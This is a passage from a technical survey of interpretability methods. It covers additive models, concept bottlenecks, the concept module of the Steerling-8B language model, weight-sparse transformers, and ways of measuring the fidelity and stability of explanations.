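*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) studies how to split a function into single-feature effects, pair effects and so on. With independent features, the parts don't overlap and have a simple formula. With correlated features, they can overlap, and the proof that the split is unique assumes that every combination of values within the features' ranges has at least some minimum probability density. This assumption fails if, for example, nobody in the records is both well paid and new to their job. The same ambiguity is present but hidden in a black box trained on those records, so correlation is a reason to read the curves cautiously but not to prefer a network.

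The number of curves is a more serious objection. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) notes that an EBM keeps at least one term for every feature and becomes much less transparent with hundreds or thousands of terms. The default setting Koike used allows five times as many pairs as features, so a table with 81 features could produce 81 curves and 405 heat maps. Anyone can still check a single prediction by sorting its contributions, but few people could keep the whole policy in mind.

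Individual plots can be hard to read too. Koike found EBM curves for the Titanic passenger data too irregular to show clear trends, and proposed a model made of a few smooth hills and valleys, each a function of two features. With 15 of these, the model's error on bicycle rentals was 66.0, between the errors of the two EBMs. In the study of conditional curves, 25 participants answered questions about how the hour affects rentals. They were right only 54% of the time with conditional curves and 34% with a curve and heat maps.

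### Which data favour which side

Rudin's case is strongest for noisy tables whose columns mean something to people, such as credit and health records. In 2018, FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to train a black box for credit risk and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests in which EBMs performed about as well as XGBoost.

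*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets, but this advantage faded in later papers. Most of the networks were simple and fully connected, so the review gives little evidence about newer black boxes. TabICLv2's lead of 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points over EBMs suggests that the claim of no difference is weaker now than in 2018, at least for small tables.

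The evidence also favours black boxes on tables with strong interactions and little noise, such as engineering measurements. On one task, predicting how loud an aircraft wing section is, Cheon and colleagues' full model had an error of 1.10 decibels, against 1.55 for an EBM with pairwise interactions. Developers often can't tell in advance which kind of table they have, which supports Rudin's proposal that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

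Additive models are poorly suited to raw images and text. Agarwal and colleagues note that these models, like decision trees, are interpretable only if their features are, which rules out raw pixels. Rudin agrees that using only a few pixels doesn't make a model interpretable, and recommends instead a network with a final layer of *prototypes*. The network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical head or wing, and adding up the similarities. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks.

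The prototypes take part in the prediction, so they aren't an explanation added afterwards. But the earlier layers, which determine what counts as similar, are as hard to interpret as those in any other network. A viewer can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether the match was based on colour, shape or background. Concept bottlenecks compute the output from human-named concepts, but the layers that recognise those concepts are also a black box.

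## Can a large language model be trained to be interpretable?

Additive models and trees need inputs that mean something on their own, and text has none. A language model's inputs and outputs are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the meaning of a token depends on the tokens around it. For example, "bank" means the edge of the water after "river" but a lender after "a loan from the". Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023) pointed out in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models* that the leading language models of the time worked with tokens rather than concepts.

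A decision tree that tested single tokens would explain very little. Adding one word at the start of a letter shifts every later token by one, so a test such as "is token 17 the word *debt*?" could give a different answer for an otherwise identical letter. Ranking tokens by their average importance over all possible texts would show little more than which words often matter.

The output is also a problem. The loan network gives one score, but a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, outputs one, and repeats this for each token it generates. Steerling-8B, a language model built to be interpretable, has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens. A tree that could output any of them would need at least that many leaves, and generating a 200-token reply would take 200 passes through the tree.

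### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues proposed a different unit of explanation for classifiers in 2020. Their *concept bottleneck* is a layer that represents each input by human-named concepts, from which the model then computes its output. Suppose a bank trains a model on applicants' letters. One part of the model, $\phi$, turns a letter $x$ into scores for concepts such as "steady employment" and "existing debts". Another part, $\psi$, often a linear formula, computes the decision from those scores alone:

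$$x\ \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ }\ c\ \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ }\ y.$$

Training requires the true outcome and a set of concept labels for each letter, and it uses two losses. The prediction loss compares $\psi(\phi(x))$ with the outcome, and the concept loss compares $\phi(x)$ with the labels. Without the concept loss, the scores could stand for anything that helped the prediction, so their names would be meaningless.

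A score can still encode more information than its name suggests, a problem called *concept leakage*. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Changing the score would have exactly the effect the explanation predicts, but a reader would misunderstand why. Koh and colleagues countered leakage by training the two parts separately, so that $\psi$ learns from the true labels and never from scores that could contain extra information.

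Twenty concepts might be enough for a loan decision, but no fixed list covers everything a model needs to continue any text. Later versions for generative models therefore added an unlabelled channel, which carries whatever the named concepts miss. This helps the model stay capable, but the more its output depends on the unlabelled channel, the less the named concepts explain it.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) brought the design to language models by training individual neurons in one layer to stand for named concepts. Its method, unlike an earlier one, doesn't need GPT-4 to label the concepts in each text, and it can handle classification datasets of over 500,000 examples. However, the concepts are specific to each task. Those for a collection of news articles include sport, business and technology. Madsen and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for training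 a general-purpose model.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Steerling-8B comes from the company Guide Labs, which released it in February 2026. It has 8.4 billion parameters, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Since no suitable list of concepts existed, Guide Labs built one in three stages:

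1. It took 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A language model gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags, such as "climate change adaptation". This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 groups that a language model rated as incoherent, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. With some extra labels for things like tone, the final list has 33,732 concepts.
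3. Guide Labs trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and ran it on 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The labels are rough. A language model rated them on held-out chunks from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), and the average was 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". The labels that came directly from the tags in stage 2 averaged 3.50. People in a small study found the concepts' names at least as fitting as names written by other people, but a well-named concept can still be assigned to the wrong chunks.

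### Splitting a token's score into concepts

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. It fills in a block of 64 masked tokens one at a time, in any order, before moving on to the next block. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because concepts tend to span several tokens. Training on masked text also trains the model to handle missing words, so an explainer can hide a word without giving the model an input unlike its training data.

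For each position in the text, the transformer's 32 layers compute a hidden state $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes $h$ straight to its output layer, which holds a list $W_y$ for every token $y$ and gives that token the score $h^\top W_y$. Steerling-8B has a *concept module* in between, which writes $h$ as a sum:

$$h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{named concepts}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{unnamed concepts}}+\underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{leftover}}.$$

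Each named concept has a vector $K_i$, which stays fixed after training, and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from $h$. The 101,196 unnamed concepts work the same way but have no labels, so training can use them for any pattern. The leftover $\varepsilon$ is the part of $h$ that the named and unnamed concepts don't account for.

Since the output layer is linear, every token's score splits in the same way:

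$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i^\top W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j^\top W_y)+\varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Suppose the text so far is "The bank approved her" and the next token might be "mortgage". With made-up numbers, the calculation could be:

| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concept: home loans | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Named concept: formal tone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
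| All unnamed concepts | | | 1.6 |
| Leftover | | | 0.5 |
| Score of "mortgage" | | | 5.0 |

A reader can find out why the model preferred "mortgage" to "holiday" by subtracting one token's contributions from the other's. Late in training, Guide Labs limited the concepts in each score to the most active ones, 32 named and 128 unnamed, so no score has more than 161 terms.

This split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues stress, because the leftover is defined as $h$ minus the other parts. It would be exact for any set of vectors, including random ones. The output layer receives the same $h$ as it would without the module, so Steerling-8B lacks the strict bottleneck of Koh's design, in which the output depends only on the concept scores. Whether the named concepts explain anything depends on how training divides $h$ among the parts.

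### Keeping the parts apart

Training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others. The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk and don't show which tokens express the concept. It therefore combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at the chunk's masked tokens $t$ into a single probability:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_t\,(1-k_{c,t}).$$

If the activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the chunk's probability is 0.84, so one clear mention is enough.

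The reconstruction loss shrinks the leftover by training the unnamed concepts to reproduce what remains of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the chunk's labeled concepts. Training also drops the leftover at random, at first 10% and later 30% of the time, so that the model can't rely on it.

The independence loss discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. Let $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the named and unnamed parts of $h$ for $M$ masked tokens, with the averages subtracted, and let $d$ be the length of $h$. The loss is

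$$\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}=\frac{1}{d^2(M-1)}\,\lVert\Psi^\top\Phi\rVert_F^2,$$

which is zero when no number in one part rises or falls in step with any number in the other. It detects only linear relationships, so the two parts could still share information in more complicated ways.

To limit leakage, Guide Labs borrowed from Koh and colleagues by giving the output layer the true concept labels early in training instead of the predicted activations. The output layer receives the labels half the time later in pretraining and never by the end, because no labels are available when people use the model. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, phasing the labels out completely during pretraining didn't affect benchmark scores, but the concept vectors matched their names much less well, scoring about 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7.

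### How much goes through the leftover channel?

Madsen and colleagues measure *concept contribution*, the share of a token's score that comes from the concept module, using absolute values:

$$\frac{|A|+|B|}{|A|+|B|+|E|},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $E$ are the total contributions of the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the leftover to that score. For "mortgage", this is $(2.9+1.6)/5.0$, or 90%, and the leftover accounts for the other 10%. In Steerling-8B, the leftover's average share was 14.9% after pretraining, 12.4% after a second stage called mid-training, and 10.7% after instruction tuning, which teaches the model to respond to requests.

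The remaining 89.3% includes the contribution of the unnamed concepts, so not all of it is explained in words. Training encourages these concepts to capture everything the labels miss, so they could account for much of the total. A developer can try to name them afterwards by looking at the tokens most associated with them, as with FLINT's attributes, but this brings back the uncertainty of post-hoc explanation.

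Using absolute values can also understate the leftover's importance. If the named concepts add 8 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts subtract 7 and the leftover adds 1, the concept contribution is 15/16, or 94%. Yet the final score is 2, and half of that comes from the leftover.

*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports that removing the leftover from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests the model doesn't depend much on the leftover, at least for those tasks. The result doesn't show that the named concepts are sufficient, since the model still had the unnamed ones. Removing both the leftover and the unnamed concepts would be a more informative test.

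Training without a leftover channel did much more harm. In another trial at 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31% without the channel and 36% with it. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible of four endings to a passage, so guessing gives 25%, and the model trained without the channel lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

### A fixed map from concepts to tokens

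The number $K_i^\top W_y$ is the effect of concept $i$ on token $y$ at full activation, and it is the same for every text. A developer can compute these numbers for all 33,732 named concepts and 100,281 tokens without running the transformer. The table of these numbers is a global explanation of the model's last step. It has about 3.4 billion entries, too many to read, but a reader can look up one concept and find the tokens with the largest values. For a concept about academic publishers, these should be tokens like "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback".

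The table doesn't show when a concept becomes active. The transformer computes this at each position in each text, and its 32 layers are as opaque as those of any other language model. Steerling-8B's table covers only the end of the path from input to output, unlike the curves of an additive model, which cover all of it. Madsen and colleagues say their definition of inherent interpretability doesn't require that people can understand the entire model.

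An auditor could still look for general patterns. If a bank used Steerling-8B to draft replies to applicants, she could add up each concept's contributions over thousands of refusal letters. These totals would summarize local explanations, as a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value does, and would hold only for letters like those in the sample. They would take much less computation than SHAP, because the model already computes the activations when it generates the text.

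Guide Labs' other explanations do require extra computation. Its software measures how much each word of the prompt mattered by computing gradients at a series of points between a masked word and the real one. To trace an output to training data, it searches an index of 11 billion chunks for similar text. Madsen and colleagues say this search finds similar chunks but doesn't establish that they influenced the output.

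### Does the concept module make the model worse?

Madsen and colleagues studied this with four families of smaller models. These were autoregressive models, which write one token after another, and diffusion models, each with and without a concept module. For each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes, estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget, and fitted a curve to the results.

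| Family | Fall in loss from ten times more compute |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 12.9% |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15.3% |

The models with concepts improved faster, so the study provides no evidence that the module hurts performance more as models grow. Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement to a disadvantage that shrinks with scale. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but 4% in Steerling-8B. Most of that 4% is two tables, each with 4,096 numbers for every named concept.

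The compute budgets for the models with concepts run from $10^{19}$ to about $3\times10^{20}$ operations, a factor of only 30, although Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used $7.6\times10^{22}$ operations, so it tests whether the curves hold far beyond that range. The best-fitting formula predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

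Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with models of similar size from other developers, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. They do not compare it with an identical model that lacks the concept module, which would be the most direct test. The table shows average benchmark scores in per cent, over seven tests for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned ones.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning |
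|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores 11% below the average of the other six models, which fits Madsen and colleagues' description of it as competitive for its compute. After instruction tuning, it scores 26% below the average of the other five models. The other models date from 2023 to 2025, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model like this could approach today's best models.

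Some of the gap comes from masking and training data rather than from concepts. Late in pretraining, Guide Labs masked too much of the text, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics and code. Mid-training on 150 billion better-chosen tokens raised MMLU from about 30% to 46% and scores on school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%. The models differ in so many ways that the benchmarks can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, but they do show that a model with one can be reasonably capable.

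### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger training runs produced more interpretable models. They use four measures, which came out as follows for Steerling-8B:

| Measure | Better when | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss: error in detecting named concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
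| Independence loss: overlap of named and unnamed parts | lower | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution: share of scores from the module | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment: match between a concept's name and its top tokens, rated 1–5 by a language model | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

All four measures improved with compute in the smaller autoregressive and diffusion models. Concept alignment depended mostly on the amount of training text, while concept loss and independence loss depended mostly on model size. The alignment result is the most persuasive of the four because no pretraining loss directly rewards a concept's vector for favouring words related to its name.

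The concept loss is less impressive than it looks because it is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. In Guide Labs' test of its labelling program, chunks had about eight labels each. A program that gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would also have a loss of about 0.002. The model's AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts, reported in Guide Labs' announcement, is better evidence.

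The predictions for Steerling-8B varied in accuracy. The fitted curves predicted a concept contribution of 0.915 and an alignment of 3.87 from compute alone, and the mid-trained model fell slightly short of both. Its independence loss was 1.55, while one formula predicted 2.16 and another 0.62. Instruction tuning then raised that loss to 2.86, so the named and unnamed parts overlapped more in the version that people would normally use. Madsen and colleagues can only speculate about why the loss rose.

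### Can people use the concepts to change the output?

If the concept vectors influence the model's output, adding one to the hidden state should make the model write about that concept. Guide Labs tried this with 72 concepts and had a language model rate each text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on its quality. After pretraining, this *steering* scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt instead scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active, however strongly Guide Labs steered toward them.

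Pretraining had not included such changes, so Guide Labs added short phases of practice with them to mid-training. These phases rewarded the model for activating the added concept and for choosing words typical of it. The scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Steering now expressed concepts more strongly than prompting had, but it still produced worse writing.

Removing a concept has side effects because its vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers the scores of others. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept about publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The final version subtracts only the positive contributions.

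Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing concepts could correct medical errors. Of the 400 patient cases they gave Steerling-8B, 144 involved a hazard such as a severe allergic reaction, and the model detected 51 of these. They then changed the activations of 20 concepts linked to each kind of hazard. In the physician-written cases, the best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Changing random concepts corrected 26 and made it miss 29, so the relevant concepts did no better than random ones.

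Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute very little to the output, partly because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. But the other 0.08% is about 27 concepts, close to the 32 that the design allows, so the low activations don't indicate failure. The model could also barely do the task. It flagged 35% of the hazardous cases and 30% of the harmless ones, so almost any disturbance might have changed its answers haphazardly. The released version also had no instruction tuning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the concepts do nothing, but it suggests that finding a concept with the right name isn't enough to correct a mistake.

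### Transformers with few connections

Steerling-8B labels what reaches the output layer, but the computation before that layer remains opaque. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tries to make that computation easier to follow. Its method forces most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero during training, so each unit has only a few connections. For a given simple task, the researchers then remove the parts of the model that the task doesn't need. This leaves a *circuit*, a network small enough for a person to study.

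On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar language-modelling loss. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task dropped sharply, so the model does depend on it. Steerling-8B's exact split can't show that the model depends on its named concepts, because the parts would add up to the correct total whatever the concepts were.

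*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers. A list of these explanations would still not fully explain the model, because one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

The method reduces capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes these models as retaining "some" language-modelling ability. Each circuit also covers only one simple behaviour, so describing everything the model does would require a great many circuits.

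To study more capable models, the OpenAI researchers train a sparse transformer alongside an existing ordinary one. They connect the two with *bridges*, linear maps that translate each model's hidden states into the other's. Training rewards accurate text prediction even when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the ordinary one. The sparse model then serves as a surrogate with matching internal steps, and its circuits explain the ordinary model only to the extent that the two agree.

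## How is the fidelity of a global explanation measured?

Any description of a network needs to be checked against the network, usually by measuring its fidelity. The formula for fidelity depends on whether the description gives decisions, scores or a ranking. A high value can mean very little, because a trivial description sometimes does almost as well.

### Matching decisions

For yes-or-no answers, the fidelity of an explanation $g$ to a model $f$ is

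$$\text{fidelity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[f(x_i)=g(x_i)\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the bank's network refuses 900 of 1,000 applicants, and a tree agrees with it on 940. The tree's fidelity is 94%. But a rule that refuses everyone has a fidelity of 90%, and it reveals nothing about how the network picks the people it approves. A simple correction is to compute how many of the constant rule's mismatches the tree avoids:

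$$\frac{0.94-0.90}{1-0.90}=0.4.$$

The tree therefore removes 40% of the mismatches, which is much less impressive than 94%.

Reporting agreement separately for each class also helps. Poyiadzi and colleagues do this by computing true-positive and true-negative rates against the black box's answers. If the tree matches 890 of the black box's 900 loan refusals but only 50 of its 100 approvals, the rates are 98.9% for refusals and 50% for approvals.

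Mismatches may also be concentrated near the decision threshold. Suppose 150 applicants have scores close to 0.5, so a small change in their applications could alter the outcome. If 45 of the tree's 60 mismatches are among them, fidelity is 70% for these applicants and 98% for everyone else.

Fidelity can differ between groups of people too. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure the largest shortfall of any group:

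$$\Delta=\max_j\bigl(\text{fidelity over everyone}-\text{fidelity in group }j\bigr).$$

In a test of four explainers on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants, fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups. For disadvantaged groups, it was up to 21% below the average. Training the explainers to do well on every group reduced the gaps in some cases but didn't eliminate them.

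Even a small number of mismatches can hide discrimination. Suppose the network approves 55% of men and 45% of women, while the tree approves 50% of each. The tree could match the network on 95% of applicants, but an auditor who read only the tree would find equal approval rates. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the error in the apparent gap between two groups equals the difference between the explanation's average signed errors in those groups. Here those errors are −5 and +5 percentage points for men and women, so the tree hides a gap of 10 points.

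### Matching scores

For a model that outputs a score, the usual measure is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-\bar f\bigr)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the model's average score. A perfect copy has an $R^2$ of 1, and an explanation that gives everyone the average has 0, so this formula already includes the comparison with a constant rule.

Other formulas lack this protection. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define fidelity for scores as

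$$1-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|}{\max\bigl(|f(x_i)|,|g(x_i)|\bigr)}.$$

If a model produces credit scores between 600 and 700, an explanation that gives everyone 650 has a fidelity of at least 0.92 by this formula.

An explanation can match a network's outputs closely and still miss what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear formula to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The formula had an $R^2$ of 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network had 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78, so training on the data gave a better linear model of costs than imitating the network did. The formula missed 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, about as much as the network's advantage over the linear model.

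Both measures average over a whole dataset. To check an explanation near one input $x$, Plumb and colleagues use *neighbourhood fidelity*, for which lower is better:

$$F(f,g,N_x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[(g(x')-f(x'))^2\bigr].$$

Here $N_x$ is a cloud of points around $x$. If it contains only $x$, the measure is called *point fidelity*, which is easy to satisfy. An explanation that always outputs the network's score for one applicant has perfect point fidelity for her, but it doesn't show how her score would change if she earned more. Averaging neighbourhood fidelity over the data tests a global formula on slightly altered applicants as well as real ones.

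Stability across inputs measures how much the explanation itself changes within the same cloud:

$$S(f,e,N_x)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim N_x}\bigl[\lVert e(x')-e(x)\rVert^2\bigr],$$

where $e(x)$ is the explanation at $x$, such as a list of coefficients. Lower values mean more stability, but that isn't always desirable. If the network ignores income once debt passes 40%, a truthful local explanation has to change at that point.

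A single global ranking can't change between inputs, so a better question is whether it holds for different kinds of people. Munoz and colleagues compare the set $T$ of top features overall with the set $T_g$ of top features in each of $G$ groups:

$$R_A=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{|T\cap T_g|}{|T\cup T_g|}.$$

If debt and income are the top two features overall and among long-serving employees, but debt and tenure are the top two among new employees, the long-serving group contributes 1 and the new group contributes 1/3, for an average score of 0.67.

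### Comparing rankings

A ranking makes no predictions, so researchers have to compare it with another ranking. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s two ranks. If one ranking puts debt, income and tenure in that order and the other swaps the first two, $\rho$ is 0.5. With only three features, a random order would match perfectly one time in six, so a high correlation over a few features is weak evidence.

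The reference ranking is often SHAP's, which is itself an estimate. SHAP's scores depend on how it defines the value of knowing only some of the inputs, and the software usually approximates the scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that even exact scores can mislead. Its example is a model with two features, each either 0 or 1. When the first is 1, the model outputs 1. When the first is 0, the model outputs 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0.

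Take the input where both features are 1. The first feature alone guarantees the output, and the second makes no difference. With all four inputs equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Knowing only the first feature raises it to 1, and knowing only the second raises it to 1.25. The SHAP values are therefore

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1.25)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(1.25-0.75)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25.$$

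On this input, SHAP attributes the output entirely to the irrelevant feature and not at all to the feature that decides it. Averaging absolute values over the four inputs gives 0.25 for the deciding feature and 0.5 for the irrelevant one, so a global ranking is less extreme, but a method that agreed with SHAP on this input would be wrong.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods, such as SHAP, whose contributions add up to the change in output and whose explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. For model classes as rich as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, for instance whether it relies on a spurious feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing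 the model directly.

### Removing a feature and retraining

Retrain-based ablation gives a reference that doesn't depend on SHAP. The importance of feature $j$ is

$$I_j=A(\text{all features})-A(\text{all features except }j),$$

where $A$ is the test accuracy of a network trained with those features. Statisticians call this approach LOCO, for "leave out covariates". *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that Shapley values are far more complicated and expensive than LOCO but offer little beyond it.

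*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which tests whole rankings of features by importance. The tester removes the top-ranked features, retrains the network five times and records the fall in accuracy, which should be steep if the ranking is good. Without retraining, accuracy might fall only because the network had never seen inputs with missing features.

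*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* points out another problem with retraining, which is that the retrained network is no longer the one that needed explaining. This may have affected the comparison of gates with ablation in the EEG study. If several features carry the same information, ROAR may show no fall in accuracy until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that ROAR also persistently favours blurry importance maps on images.

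*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that when several variables are perfectly correlated, the importance of any one of them is impossible to estimate, and that the appropriate confidence interval is infinitely wide.

### Stability across training runs

Correlated features also make rankings change when a developer retrains the same model with a different random seed. One can measure this by training $M$ models and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs:

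$$\text{stability}=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho(r_a,r_b),$$

where $r_a$ is the ranking from run $a$. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. In their lending example, income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated. Over 20 retrained models, SHAP can name income as the main factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half, so the reason a lender gives for a refusal could depend on the seed.

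If two features are interchangeable in the data, some training runs produce a model that relies more on the first, and others produce one that relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs. Caraker and colleagues prove that with such features, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across runs and decisive about every pair.

To find out whether one feature really outranks another, they take the difference in importance in each of $M$ runs and compute

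$$Z=\frac{\bar\Delta}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt M},$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation. If debt leads income by 0.02 on average over 25 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, $Z$ is 1. That is below the usual cutoff of 1.96, so the order is unsettled. Averaging the importances of at least 25 models reduces reversals to under 1%, at the price of reporting ties between interchangeable features.

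An average over 25 networks describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but the bank uses only one of them. A ranking that changes between runs may therefore describe each network correctly, though the changes are a reason not to treat it as a fact about borrowers.

The explainer can also be unstable. Munoz and colleagues test this by refitting a surrogate to random resamples of the data and checking whether the surrogate keeps using the same features. They leave the black box unchanged, so any change in the features can't come from retraining it.

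### Agreement and faithfulness

A tree can test a different input from the one the network uses and still have perfect fidelity. Suppose that, in the bank's records, the people who earn over 30,000 are exactly those who have been in their job for at least five years. If one network approves people above that income and another approves people with that tenure, a tree that tests income has 100% fidelity to both, even on applicants held out for testing, but it correctly describes only how the first network decides.

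More records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. The auditor has to break the pattern, for example by raising every applicant's income to 40,000 and leaving tenure unchanged. The first network then approves everyone, while the second makes the same decisions as before.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this difference for language models. They wanted to know when a model whose weights are public can explain one that people can only query. They gave 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question $x$, they recorded the log-odds of "yes", $\ell(x)$, and the change $\Delta\ell$ after deleting one sentence. For a surrogate $S$ and a target $T$, they then computed two squared correlations:

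$$F_{\text{pred}}=r^2(\ell_S,\ell_T),\qquad F_{\text{attr}}=r^2(\Delta\ell_S,\Delta\ell_T).$$

Chlenski and colleagues measured how well pairs of models agree on the output and on which sentences matter. The median agreement over all pairs was 0.72 for the output and 0.45 for the sentences. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the second median fell to 0.17.

The models agreed on outputs partly because they got the same questions right, much as a rule that always gives the same answer scores well when that answer is common. Median agreement was 0.50 on outputs and 0.43 on reasons for questions whose correct answer was yes, and 0.41 and 0.43 for those whose correct answer was no. So among questions with the same correct answer, the models agreed about equally well on outputs and on reasons, and not very closely on either.

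Similar internal workings weren't good evidence either. The open models' attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each part of the text, were almost the same (median similarity 0.90). But one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in how deleting sentences affected another model's answers.

A surrogate can still be useful for some inputs. Qwen 2.5-14B was right 82% of the time about which sentence most influenced GPT-4o on the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. On the first group, choosing a sentence at random would be right 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shares the most words with the question was right 63% of the time, so more than half of the apparent success didn't require a surrogate. Chlenski and colleagues couldn't test the Claude or GPT-5 models because the probabilities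 the method needs aren't available to users.

### Testing on different data

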